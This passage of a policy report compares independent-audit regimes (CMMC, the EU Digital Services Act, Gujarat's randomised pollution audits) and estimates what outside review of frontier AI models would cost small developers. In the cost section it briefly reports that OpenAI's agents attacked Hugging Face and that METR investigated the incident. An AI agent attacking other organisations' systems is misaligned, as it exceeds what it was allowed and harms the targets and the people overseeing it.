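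Individual prices vary for the same reason. Lyndon Lattie, who runs the five-person company SmartCert, told a House subcommittee on 18 November that his company had been quoted just under $200,000, or about $40,000 per employee. According to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, the quote covered preparation, an outside assessor and any repairs needed to pass. Magna5 puts the assessment alone at tens of thousands of dollars, which is consistent with the Department's estimate of $31,234 for the assessor.

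Contractors' own comments also suggest that the assessor is only part of the problem. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the Department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for feedback, and that over half supported the suspension. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, citing an investigation by Federal News Network, says that internal summaries of 997 responses often mention software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and confusion about which information needs protection. Some respondents also complained about assessors' fees. Suspending outside assessments removes those fees but leaves most of the other expenses, unless contractors ignore the requirements because no assessor is checking.

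### Was there a shortage of assessors?

There were few assessors for the number of contractors. Continuum GRC's *The November 2026 CMMC Deadline and What to Expect* counts about 97 authorised assessment firms for more than 80,000 companies. LowerPlane's *CMMC 2.0* (2026) estimated in March that there were fewer than 600 active assessors, that the programme needed 2,000 to 3,000, and that about 1.4% of contractors had a valid certificate.

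Reports of waiting times conflict. An executive quoted by Secureframe said some assessors were booking eight months ahead while others could start the following week. KLC Consulting's *CMMC Assessment Bottleneck* says the firm's assessors are booked well into 2027. But Redspin, another assessment firm, told ExecutiveGov that it had an opening around November and disputed that waits were long. Magna5 says many assessors had spare capacity for months because contractors weren't ready. All of these companies sell CMMC services, so they gain from persuading contractors to book early or the Department to resume the programme.

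The worst shortage of assessors was probably still to come. By a rough calculation, 600 assessors each spending 40 hours a week on assessments for 45 weeks a year could certify 9,000 small firms a year, at 120 hours per firm. That is more than the 2,600 or so certifications the Department expected in the second year of the phase-in, but far fewer than the peak of about 16,000 a year that KLC Consulting projects. The Department could have slowed the rollout to match the supply of assessors, as it had done before, without suspending the requirement altogether.

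Some contractors are getting certified anyway. In a survey by Redspin, 78.2% of respondents said they were still working towards certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Only 23.3% of the prime contractors surveyed were relaxing their demands on subcontractors. Redspin's respondents may be unusually keen on certification, but the survey suggests that large customers can sustain demand for independent review when the law doesn't require it.

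The Department's task force has suggested clearer marking of CUI, credit for work done under other security standards, and possibly restarting outside certification with a narrower scope. The Cyber AB, which accredits assessors, supports cutting unnecessary paperwork but insists that nothing can replace a third-party check. The Department has not announced a new date.

### Who would assign an AI model's level

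CMMC shows that a government can base a tiered system on risk and still require independent review of very small companies. It also shows that such a system is vulnerable if those companies have to pay for the review. The Department required the same outside review of small firms as of large ones but gave the small firms no subsidy, even though the review cost them almost as much. When the cost became a political problem, the Department dropped the outside review for large contractors as well, although they could easily afford it.

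Under CMMC, a contractor can save money by keeping its CUI on a separate part of its network and having only that part assessed. A small AI developer would find it hard to isolate its risks this way, because the dangerous model may be its entire business.

The most important difference is how a company gets its level. A defence contractor can, in principle, find its level in the contract. The Department knows what information it is sharing and sets the level before work begins, so the contractor can't choose an easier review by describing its data as harmless. But somebody has to test an AI model to find out whether it is dangerous. If the developer runs those tests, as under the EU code's exception for similar models, it effectively decides how independent its reviewer will be.

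Giving the decision to a public authority would remove that conflict of interest, but officials make mistakes too. Witnesses at the November hearing complained that the Department and its main contractors mark information inconsistently, so small firms sometimes protect a whole package of data when only a little of it is sensitive. Officials who mark a drawing as more sensitive than it is don't pay for the extra security. An AI regulator might likewise put a harmless model in the strictest level, since the developer would bear the cost and the regulator would be blamed if a dangerous model received too little checking.

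An AI model's level could also become outdated quickly, because a developer can make the model more capable through further training or by connecting it to new tools. A three-year cycle would therefore be far too slow. Davies already considers CMMC too dependent on assessments at a single point in time.

A regulator could start every new frontier model at a strict level of checking and relax it after an independent test. But the test would have a fixed cost, which a forty-person developer would have to pay before learning whether it needed a full review. The government could pay for the initial test, as the Defense Department does for its own assessors at Level 3.

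## Independent audits of very large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires outside audits based on a service's number of users, which is easier to measure than how dangerous an AI model is. The largest online platforms and search engines must assess each year the risks they pose to society, such as the sale of illegal goods or harm to children. They must also pay an outside auditor to check this assessment and their compliance with the Act's other duties. An AI developer's risk assessment is similar because the company also judges the dangers of its own product. Platforms have published two rounds of audits and part of a third.

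### Forty-five million users

A service enters the top tier when it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population, and the European Commission designates it. The extra duties begin four months later. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, the Commission adjusts the threshold if the population changes by at least 5%.

By the end of August 2026 the Commission had designated 28 services, including the newly added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). ChatGPT counts as a search engine because it can search the web. From January 2027 OpenAI must therefore assess ChatGPT's risks to minors, elections and users' well-being, on top of its duties under the EU's rules for AI models. The first audit report is due about a year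 later.

Platforms with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets are exempt from most of the duties that apply specifically to platforms. They must still give people a way to report illegal content.

Platforms in between must also handle complaints about their moderation decisions, prioritize reports from approved "trusted flaggers", and suspend users who often post clearly illegal content. Marketplaces must make reasonable efforts to check at random whether official databases list their products as illegal. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) explains that national authorities enforce these rules. But a platform with 44 million users does not have to assess its systemic risks or undergo an outside audit.

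The exemption for small firms ends once the Commission designates a service as a very large online platform. Suppose a forty-person company with €8 million in turnover runs a photo-sharing app that grows from 44 million to 46 million EU users. After designation, the company would move straight from the lightest tier to the heaviest, and it could leave that tier only after a full year below 45 million users. Counting users makes sense for platforms because illegal content usually does more damage when more people see it. User counts are a worse guide to the danger of an AI model, since one user might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

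### The rules in Article 37

Under Article 37 of the Act, the platform pays for its audit, chooses the auditor, and has to check that the auditor meets the Act's conditions on independence. No public body licenses auditors for this work.

The main rule on conflicts of interest, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, bars auditors that have sold related services to the platform in the previous 12 months and requires auditors to promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. But the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the detailed rules for these audits, still allows a firm that audits the platform's annual accounts to carry them out. EY, for example, audits the accounts of Meta and Alphabet, so if it upsets either company, it could lose more than the fee for a DSA audit.

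The auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result, and no auditor may serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row. This limit keeps the auditor and the platform from becoming too close. But there is no minimum term, so a platform can replace its auditor after a single critical report.

The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and may not interfere with the work. It sends the full report to the Commission and the national regulator, and has three months to publish a version without confidential or dangerous details. If the auditor recommends changes, the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't.

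While the Act was still a proposal, the Counter Extremism Project (2021), an advocacy group, called for auditing to be separated from consulting and for the Commission to help define audit standards. The final Act largely met the first request. On standards, it lets the Commission make binding rules on how auditors work, which the Commission did in the 2024 regulation. It also requires the Commission to promote voluntary standards.

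The Act does not lower the cost of the audit for platforms with little money. The separate fee that platforms pay the Commission for supervision is easier to afford, since it rises with the number of users but can't exceed 0.05% of the company's worldwide net income. A company with €200 million in net income would pay at most €100,000, and one with no profit would pay nothing. Legislators could fund audits of AI developers in a similar way.

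### Nearly everyone fails overall

Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round. Of the other two, FTI Consulting audited X and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the results of the two rounds, including KPMG's own audits.

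| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall | 16 | 19 |
| Positive with comments overall | 1 | 1 |
| Positive overall | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Findings on individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The first-round totals are calculated from KPMG's percentages. Scott (2024), in *5 Things to Know about the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*, instead counts the audit reports for every service except Wikipedia as negative, probably because KPMG treats two of those reports as having no overall opinion.

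The overall opinion reveals little because a single negative finding makes the whole opinion negative. If an auditor checks 50 duties and each has an independent 6% chance of a negative finding, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.94^50, or about 95%. A platform with one late notification would get the same overall result as one with twenty serious failures.

The percentages for individual duties are more useful, but they appear to leave out cases in which the auditor reached no conclusion. Suppose a platform breaches 10 of its 100 duties. If the auditor reports all 10 breaches, 10% of its conclusions are negative. If it reaches no conclusion on five of them, the share falls to 5 out of 95, or about 5%, even though the platform has breached the same number of duties.

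Wikipedia had no negative findings in the first round and the highest share in the second, at 23%. Some of this increase may come from how KPMG counted findings. Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the Act, and KPMG applied it to every duty in that article, so one failure could count several times.

### Precise duties and vague ones

Auditors were willing to criticise the companies that paid them. In the first round, they found that Facebook and Instagram had misreported how many accounts they suspended, and that Apple had been too slow to remove apps that failed its verification process. Scott reports that the companies agreed to fix such problems.

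But the auditors gave clear answers much less often when the question itself was vague. KPMG's figures for the second round include these four duties:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptly tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to appeal | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
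| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors' conclusions were plainly positive or negative in 91% of cases on keeping documents, but in only 37% on identifying risks. The platforms may be better at assessing risks than at notifying people, which would explain some of the difference in negative findings, but not why auditors so often added comments or reached no conclusion. KPMG attributes the many comments to the "broad and subjective interpretation" of the rules on risk, and sees a need for more guidance.

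The last duty in the table requires adequacy assurance, because the auditor must judge whether the platform's safeguards work. Albert finds that first-round auditors mostly checked procedures instead, such as whether the platform had documented its assessment and linked each risk to a safeguard. For instance, platforms must assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on risk. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but did not name any feature that the platform had failed to assess.

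### Platforms wrote their own benchmarks

Under the Act, platforms must deal with some complaints in a "timely" manner and suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. An auditor can't check either duty without deciding what these words mean. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) found that EY left that decision to Meta. The audit contract barred EY from interpreting the law, and EY wrote in its report that Meta was responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Facebook defined "timely" as 72 hours, and its threshold for "frequently" started at seven violations in a year.

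Holznagel argues that an auditor who accepts the platform's definitions is checking compliance with the platform's reading of the law, not with the law itself. The Commission's rules are partly responsible, because they require auditors to base their criteria on benchmarks supplied by the platform. If the platform meets its benchmark but the auditor has doubts about that benchmark, the right conclusion is "positive with comments". For example, a platform that set a 72-hour limit and always took the full 72 hours could still pass, even if the auditor thought 24 hours would be a better limit.

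The Illinois audit of AI developers has the same weakness.

EY examined some aspects of YouTube's algorithmic systems but expressly gave no opinion on their design, operation or monitoring. It explained that algorithms may not work consistently and can contain their programmers' biases. Holznagel replies that these are reasons to examine them more closely. The systems that recommend videos are among the main sources of the risks that YouTube has to assess, so the audit left one of the most important questions largely unanswered.

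Other researchers doubt the evidence behind the findings. Zornetta (2026) examined all 19 first-round reports in *Beyond Self-Reporting* and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data. Scott observes that auditors relied almost entirely on the companies' internal processes. In EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law considers the risk assessments unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability in their current form.

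### Withheld conclusions and a replaced auditor

In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no opinion on the main duties to assess and reduce risks, because the Commission was already investigating the platforms. For Facebook, EY withheld its conclusions on 14 provisions in total. The auditors were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong. The auditors say they held back because the Commission may have important evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects they also worry about legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

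The Commission's rules allow an auditor to withhold a conclusion if it can't be confident enough, as long as it explains why. Holznagel doesn't think an investigation is a good enough reason, and points out that EY reported full cooperation from Facebook. As of December 2025 the Commission had not formally taken a position. If it accepts investigations as a reason, the public will get no independent opinion on the duties a regulator suspects a platform of breaching.

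FTI departed from the industry's position when it audited X, giving negative conclusions on X's handling of risk despite an open investigation. It did so partly because X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but couldn't produce it. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law. X then replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation.

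X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, and European rules for financial audits require companies to do so periodically. But of the 19 platforms in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second. Article 37 would have allowed X to choose a new auditor because it expected an easier report.

FTI wrongly found that X gave researchers the access to public data that the Act requires. The Commission found that X did not, and in December 2025 fined it €120 million for this and other breaches.

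The conditions in Article 37 limit an auditor's financial reasons to please its client, but do much less about its reasons to avoid difficult judgements. A large accounting firm can afford to lose one platform as a client, but it may still prefer vague comments to an opinion that a regulator could later contradict. Because three firms in the same industry group did almost all of the first audits, their caution quickly became normal practice. With more auditors, a regulator could at least have compared different approaches.

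### Clearer standards in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, which explain what platforms should do about age checks, default settings and other features. They aren't binding, but most companies now measure themselves against them, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Pornhub still refuses to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors. FTI had reached the same finding a year earlier, so the guidelines can't fully explain it, but they make such a finding easier to defend.

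Audits now also cover two codes of conduct, on hate speech and disinformation, for the platforms that sign them. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* describes the disinformation code as new to the third round of audits. Not all of that round's reports were out by 1 December 2026.

The Commission has begun to judge the substance of risk assessments itself. In May 2026 it fined the marketplace Temu €200 million for an inadequate risk assessment, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026). The decision came from the Commission's own investigation, and Temu had not published its required audit report by December 2025. An independent auditor must now check whether Temu carries out the specific plan of remedies that the Commission accepted in October, as Fakti.bg's *EC* (2026) reports.

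The Commission is also evaluating the whole Act. It is collecting evidence until 22 January 2027 and aims to finish by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

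## A field experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

BDO might have given X the same verdict if a regulator had appointed it. Testing whether an audit's result depends on who chooses and pays the auditor requires giving similar firms auditors on different terms, then checking the auditors' work. Four economists did this in 2009 and 2010 with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that auditors whom the factories chose and paid often made up readings that complied with the law. Most of this stopped when someone else chose and paid the auditors and checked their work.

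### Audits for less than the cost of measuring

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Every year, each plant likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons. The auditor measured pollutants in the air and wastewater and sent the results to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

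The written rules were stricter than those in the Illinois AI law. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for a false report, and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But a plant could still shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors and plants told the economists that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200, and plants in the study paid 24,000 on average. Visiting a typical textile plant and analysing the required samples cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the samples.

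Gujarat also had tiers of audit requirements, based on what a plant made, how much waste water it produced and where it sent that water. The most polluting plants had to use an engineering college or similar institution as their auditor, while those in the next tier used private audit firms. A dye maker that produced less than 25,000 litres of waste water a day needed no audit. The experiment covered the plants that used private firms.

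### The new system

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The plants were small or medium-sized, with less than about $2 million in capital investment, and most made textiles. The economists randomly assigned half of a longer provisional list to the new system, then removed ineligible plants from both halves, leaving 233 plants under the new system and 240 under the old one.

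Under the new system, the economists assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. They raised a central fund for the study, which paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. For each pollutant, the economists calculated

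d = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the repeat readings, a measure of how widely they vary. If an auditor reported 140, the college found 220 and s was 100, d would be −0.8. The economists averaged these scores for each auditor. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed at 45,000.

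### How the repeat readings exposed false reports

A single repeat reading can't prove an auditor lied, because a plant's pollution varies from day to day. But across many plants, honest audits and repeat readings should show roughly the same pattern. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, where the auditors didn't know this could happen.

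The legal limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and droplets from boiler chimneys, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of that limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit, and the colleges found 59%. If plants had been cutting their emissions just enough to comply, the colleges' readings would have clustered below the limit too.

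| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over repeat readings, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Average payment per audit | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |

The new system thus removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, but not all of them.

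### The plants' response

The economists measured pollution again about six months after the last audits. Plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the economists capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

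The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many were still over the limit afterwards. These plants risked the heaviest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. An honest AI audit may change a developer's conduct less if the penalties are weak, as they would be for ignoring an IVO's advice under the FRONTIER Act.

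A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes a parallel experiment that tested whether more frequent government inspections would also reduce pollution. The average rose from 1.4 to 3.1 inspections a year per plant. The board sent more than twice as many citations, but pollution fell by only about half as much as under the audit reform, and the fall was not statistically significant. These preliminary results give some reason to doubt that visiting a company more often, as Massachusetts proposes for AI developers, can make up for a weakness elsewhere in the system.

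### One package, several possible causes

The economists introduced the reforms together, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, higher fees or repeat readings. The sample was too small to test each one separately. They also expected some of the reforms to fail if introduced alone. An auditor might take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked it, and a plant that could still choose its auditor would still look for a lenient one.

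When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution levels auditors reported jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new system, with no similar jump at the others. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped, although the economists had not randomised its timing. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors who had recently had a reading repeated became more accurate at plants under the old system.

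Better auditors joining the new system can't alone explain the results. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system. The firms evidently knew how to measure and report pollution accurately, but did so less often when the plant was their customer. A licence that tests only a reviewer's expertise wouldn't have solved this problem.

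### What the honest audits cost

The new audits cost 21,000 rupees more than the old ones, an increase of 88%. But the economists estimate that an auditor who had been skipping the measurements would have to spend about 26,000 rupees more on travel, sampling and laboratory work to do them properly. So the higher fee mainly paid for work that plants were already supposed to be buying. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a fund added little to the cost.

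The repeat readings added about $180 per plant per year. That is a fifth of the $900 audit fee, in line with the fifth of readings that the colleges repeated. A regulator could save money by repeating fewer, but auditors would run less risk of being caught.

The economists tentatively estimate total costs of about $1,300 per plant, including equipment to reduce pollution, and benefits of $7,300. In the companion report, Duflo and colleagues say they can't rule out that the reform left society no better off.

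An AI developer that already pays for a thorough review therefore doesn't have to pay much more for an independent one, because having someone else choose the reviewer should add mostly administrative costs. A developer that now buys a superficial review would face a much larger increase, because a thorough review takes more work.

In the companion report, the economists say they think their reform would matter less for Gujarat's most polluting plants, because the large, mostly non-profit institutions that audit them have reputations to protect and less need to win business. They had no data on those audits. If they are right, the plants audited by small private firms are the ones that need the stricter rules on independence. An AI start-up that hires a small consultancy could present the same problem.

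### Choosing the auditor and paying for the audit

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can influence the choice, and the plant pays a fixed fee.

This arrangement could work if choosing an auditor does more harm than paying one. Pensamiento and Valdés tested this in *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, an experiment in which some participants acted as firms and others as auditors. In one version the firm neither chose nor paid its auditor, in another it only paid, and in a third it did both. According to the online appendix, firms clicked a button to pay while the auditors watched a waiting screen, so that everyone knew where the money came from. Auditors were more lenient when the firm had both chosen and paid them, especially when the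 evidence looked bad for the firm. Payment alone made no difference. The chosen auditors were no more likely to believe the firm was well run, so they seem to have been returning a favour.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2015), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid. But the suppliers that paid may have differed in other ways from those that didn't.

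India has since extended random assignment to environmental audits nationwide. The Environment Audit Rules issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) leave fees to later guidelines. They also mention audits that a company assigns itself, so how widely random assignment is used will depend partly on how officials apply the rules.

### Mixed results in Italy and South Korea

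Italian mayors used to choose the auditors of their towns' budgets. From late 2012, officials drew auditors at random whenever the previous auditor's term ended. Two studies of this reform reach opposite conclusions about its effect on budgets.

*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) finds that towns' budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly because towns collected more property tax. *Auditors' Conflict of Interest* (Barone, Conti and colleagues, 2020) instead finds that reported surpluses fell and signs of financial distress increased, and concludes that the new auditors were exposing problems the old ones had hidden. The studies use different measures and comparison groups, which may explain part of the disagreement.

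Both studies present their result as a success for independence, even though one found better budgets and the other worse. Neither had repeat readings like Gujarat's to show which accounts were true. Barone and colleagues looked for manipulation indirectly, using Benford's law, under which the first digit of many naturally occurring numbers is *n* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*n*), so about 30% should start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Random assignment brought the towns' accounts closer to this pattern in central and southern Italy, but had no detectable effect in the country as a whole.

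Making auditors more independent could also leave them less knowledgeable. Vannutelli finds larger effects where mayors had probably influenced their auditors most, but also where the new auditors had more expertise. The reform was also politically fragile, and in 2019 large municipalities won back the right to choose the head of their audit committees.

South Korea lets listed companies choose their auditor for six years, after which the regulator appoints one for three. Kim and Kim associate this system, introduced in 2019, with better financial reporting. The evidence in Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* is weaker. One sign of manipulated profits disappeared in the year before the regulator's auditor arrived, but companies argue that the prospect of any new auditor would have had the same effect. The analysis found no evidence of better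 audits among companies that were assigned an auditor because they had breached financial criteria.

### From chimneys to AI models

In Gujarat, the auditors and the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same methods, and compared the results with a legal limit. AI evaluators don't have such shared methods and limits for most of what they assess, so honest evaluators may disagree. Paying them for accuracy could then encourage each to guess what others will conclude.

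Repeat checks would work better for narrower questions. A second evaluator could run the same cyberattack test on the same version of a model, or check whether a developer held the safety meetings that an auditor recorded. The developer would have to keep the model version, the test settings and the records. A regulator could penalise auditors for errors on these questions, but treat disagreements about adequacy as a reason for further review.

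The small number of reviewers is a harder problem. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If each were equally likely to be drawn every year, the chance that this year's auditor returns within the next three years would be 1 − (41/42)³, or about 7%. With three candidates, it would be 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. A lenient reviewer would be no more likely to be drawn, but might still hope for consulting work or access to the developer's next model for its own research. Excluding everyone with such ties could leave no candidates. Brundage and colleagues share this worry, but still want auditors to stop depending on their clients' money before the industry grows much larger.

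A draw among all reviewers could also send a cybersecurity specialist to assess biological risks. ARI's proposal to have the government assign a second verifier partly avoids this by handling each area of risk separately. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. For a frontier developer, a regulator might draw from the reviewers qualified in one kind of risk and assign the one selected for two or three years, during which the developer could not dismiss it.

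## What independent review would cost a small AI developer

Paying for independent review would be harder for a forty-person developer than for a rival with billions in revenue. How much harder depends on which costs grow with the size of the firm.

### What experts, computers and tests cost

The reviews described in the new laws and bills have no public price yet, because no AI developer has had to buy one and evaluators usually work under confidential contracts. The most direct estimates come from Brundage and colleagues, who guess $300,000 to $600,000 for their lightest audit and $1 million or more for the next level. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, published by the research group FAR.AI, suggests that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities could cost millions of dollars a year.

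A published budget allows a rough check of these estimates. AVERI, a think tank Miles Brundage founded to promote AI auditing, wants $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). That is about $464,000 per person per year. AVERI doesn't audit developers itself, but an auditor would need similar experts. At that rate, eight people working for four months would cost $1.24 million, which fits the estimate for the second level.

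Computing adds to the cost. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, spent about $40,000 to put nine models through nine sets of tests once. Running everything eight times to check whether the results are reliable would cost about $320,000, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

METR used even more when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits in six days, mostly because an OpenAI model read the agents' 70,000 messages. OpenAI supplied the credits free. A small developer could also offer its own model free, but somebody would have to buy access if the reviewer needed another company's model.

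Reviewers also need good tests, which are expensive to build. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal of the evaluation company EquiStamp says a harder cybersecurity test would require buying information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Information about ten flaws could therefore cost up to $1 million before testing began.

Governments have paid similar amounts. In 2024 DSIT, the British science and technology ministry, valued a contract for chemical and biological tests at £950,000. The EU's AI Office offered €9.08 million, in six lots, for help assessing general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* lists the lots, including €1.8 million for weapons risks, €2 million for cyberattacks and €1.8 million for loss of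 control. These contracts also pay for research, and evaluators can use the resulting tests on many models, so a review of one developer should cost much less than the total.

### Which costs grow with the firm

| Part of the review | Does it grow with the firm? |
|---|---|
| Preparing records | A little. A small firm has fewer records to gather but may have to write some for the first time |
| Secure access | Hardly. One reviewer needs much the same protected room, equipment checks and activity log as ten |
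| Learning the system | Hardly. Each developer has its own software, training methods and safeguards |
| Legal terms | Hardly. Lawyers negotiate confidentiality, publication and liability once per contract |
| Minimum expert team | Hardly. A biologist can't stand in for a security specialist |
| Number of models | Yes |
| Risk areas | Only if the firm's models can do more kinds of harm |
| Number of sites | Yes |
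| Monitoring between reviews | Yes, with the number of systems and how often they change |

For a small developer, the cost of a review depends most on the number of risk areas it must cover. A general-purpose model can answer questions about viruses, software flaws and many other subjects, however few people built it. A small firm therefore can't expect its review to need fewer specialists just because it has fewer staff.

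Suppose a reviewer charges every developer $1.2 million a year to learn its system, arrange secure access and provide a minimum team, plus $600,000 for each frontier model and $200,000 for each site. A developer with one model and one site pays $2 million. A developer with six models and five sites pays $5.8 million, or 2.9 times as much. If the larger developer has 200 times the revenue, the smaller one spends about 69 times as large a share of its revenue on review.

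These prices are assumptions, but the general pattern seems likely to hold. The Defense Department's estimates for cybersecurity certification imply that an even larger share of the cost is fixed.

### The same fee measured against revenue and spending

A fee of $2 million a year comes to $6 million over 36 months, the period the FRONTIER Act uses to sort developers into tiers. The table compares this fee and two others with the revenue and AI spending of a developer at the minimum for each tier.

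| Yearly fee | Middle tier: share of revenue | Middle tier: share of AI spending | Top tier: share of revenue | Top tier: share of AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 3% | 0.15% | 0.03% | 0.015% |
| $2 million | 12% | 0.6% | 0.12% | 0.06% |
| $10 million | 60% | 3% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

A year of independent review would cost the middle-tier developer $2 million. A lobbyist for the company could truthfully describe that as 12% of its revenue, while a supporter of the bill could truthfully call it a 0.6% increase in its AI spending. The company spent 20 times what it earned, so investors are paying for almost everything it does. It spends about $900,000 a day on AI, so the review would cost little more than two days' spending.

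For a company like this, spending is the better guide to whether it can afford the review. But past spending can overstate what a developer can afford, since the money is gone and investors may have lost interest in providing more. The same $6 million fee would also be a serious burden for a start-up that spent only $60 million over three years, because it would take a tenth of the budget.

A top-tier developer would probably pay more than $2 million, because it has more models and needs an IVO as well as an auditor. Even at $10 million a year, the reviews would cost 0.6% of the minimum revenue for that tier.

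### Who would bear a real burden

No current US law requires the start-up with $60 million to hire an outside reviewer, and the FRONTIER Act wouldn't either. Current rules don't cover most of the developers that could struggle to pay for a review.

Costs rise most abruptly for a firm that has just crossed a threshold. If a developer had spent $1 billion and its 36-month revenue rose from $49.9 million to $50.1 million, the federal bill would add $6 million in costs over the next 36 months, compared with $200,000 in extra sales. The U.S. House of Representatives text would also charge middle- and top-tier developers a registration fee to cover the government's expenses, but it doesn't specify how to divide the fee between small and large payers. The Illinois threshold causes less difficulty because $2 million is only 0.4% of $500 million in yearly revenue.

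The EU code is the main exception, because it calls for outside evaluation whatever the developer's income. Tarn, the imagined company with €6 million in yearly turnover and €300 million from investors, might pay €1 million for an evaluation. That would be a sixth of its turnover but only 0.3% of its investors' money. A similar company with €10 million from investors would have serious difficulty paying for the evaluation, although it probably couldn't afford to train such a large model either.

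University and non-profit labs are not usually subject to the American audits, because most of them could not afford to train a frontier language model. Hugging Face estimates that training one costs $50 million to $100 million. But gross revenue is an odd measure for a university, because one that runs large hospitals could exceed $500 million a year while its AI lab relies on modest grants.

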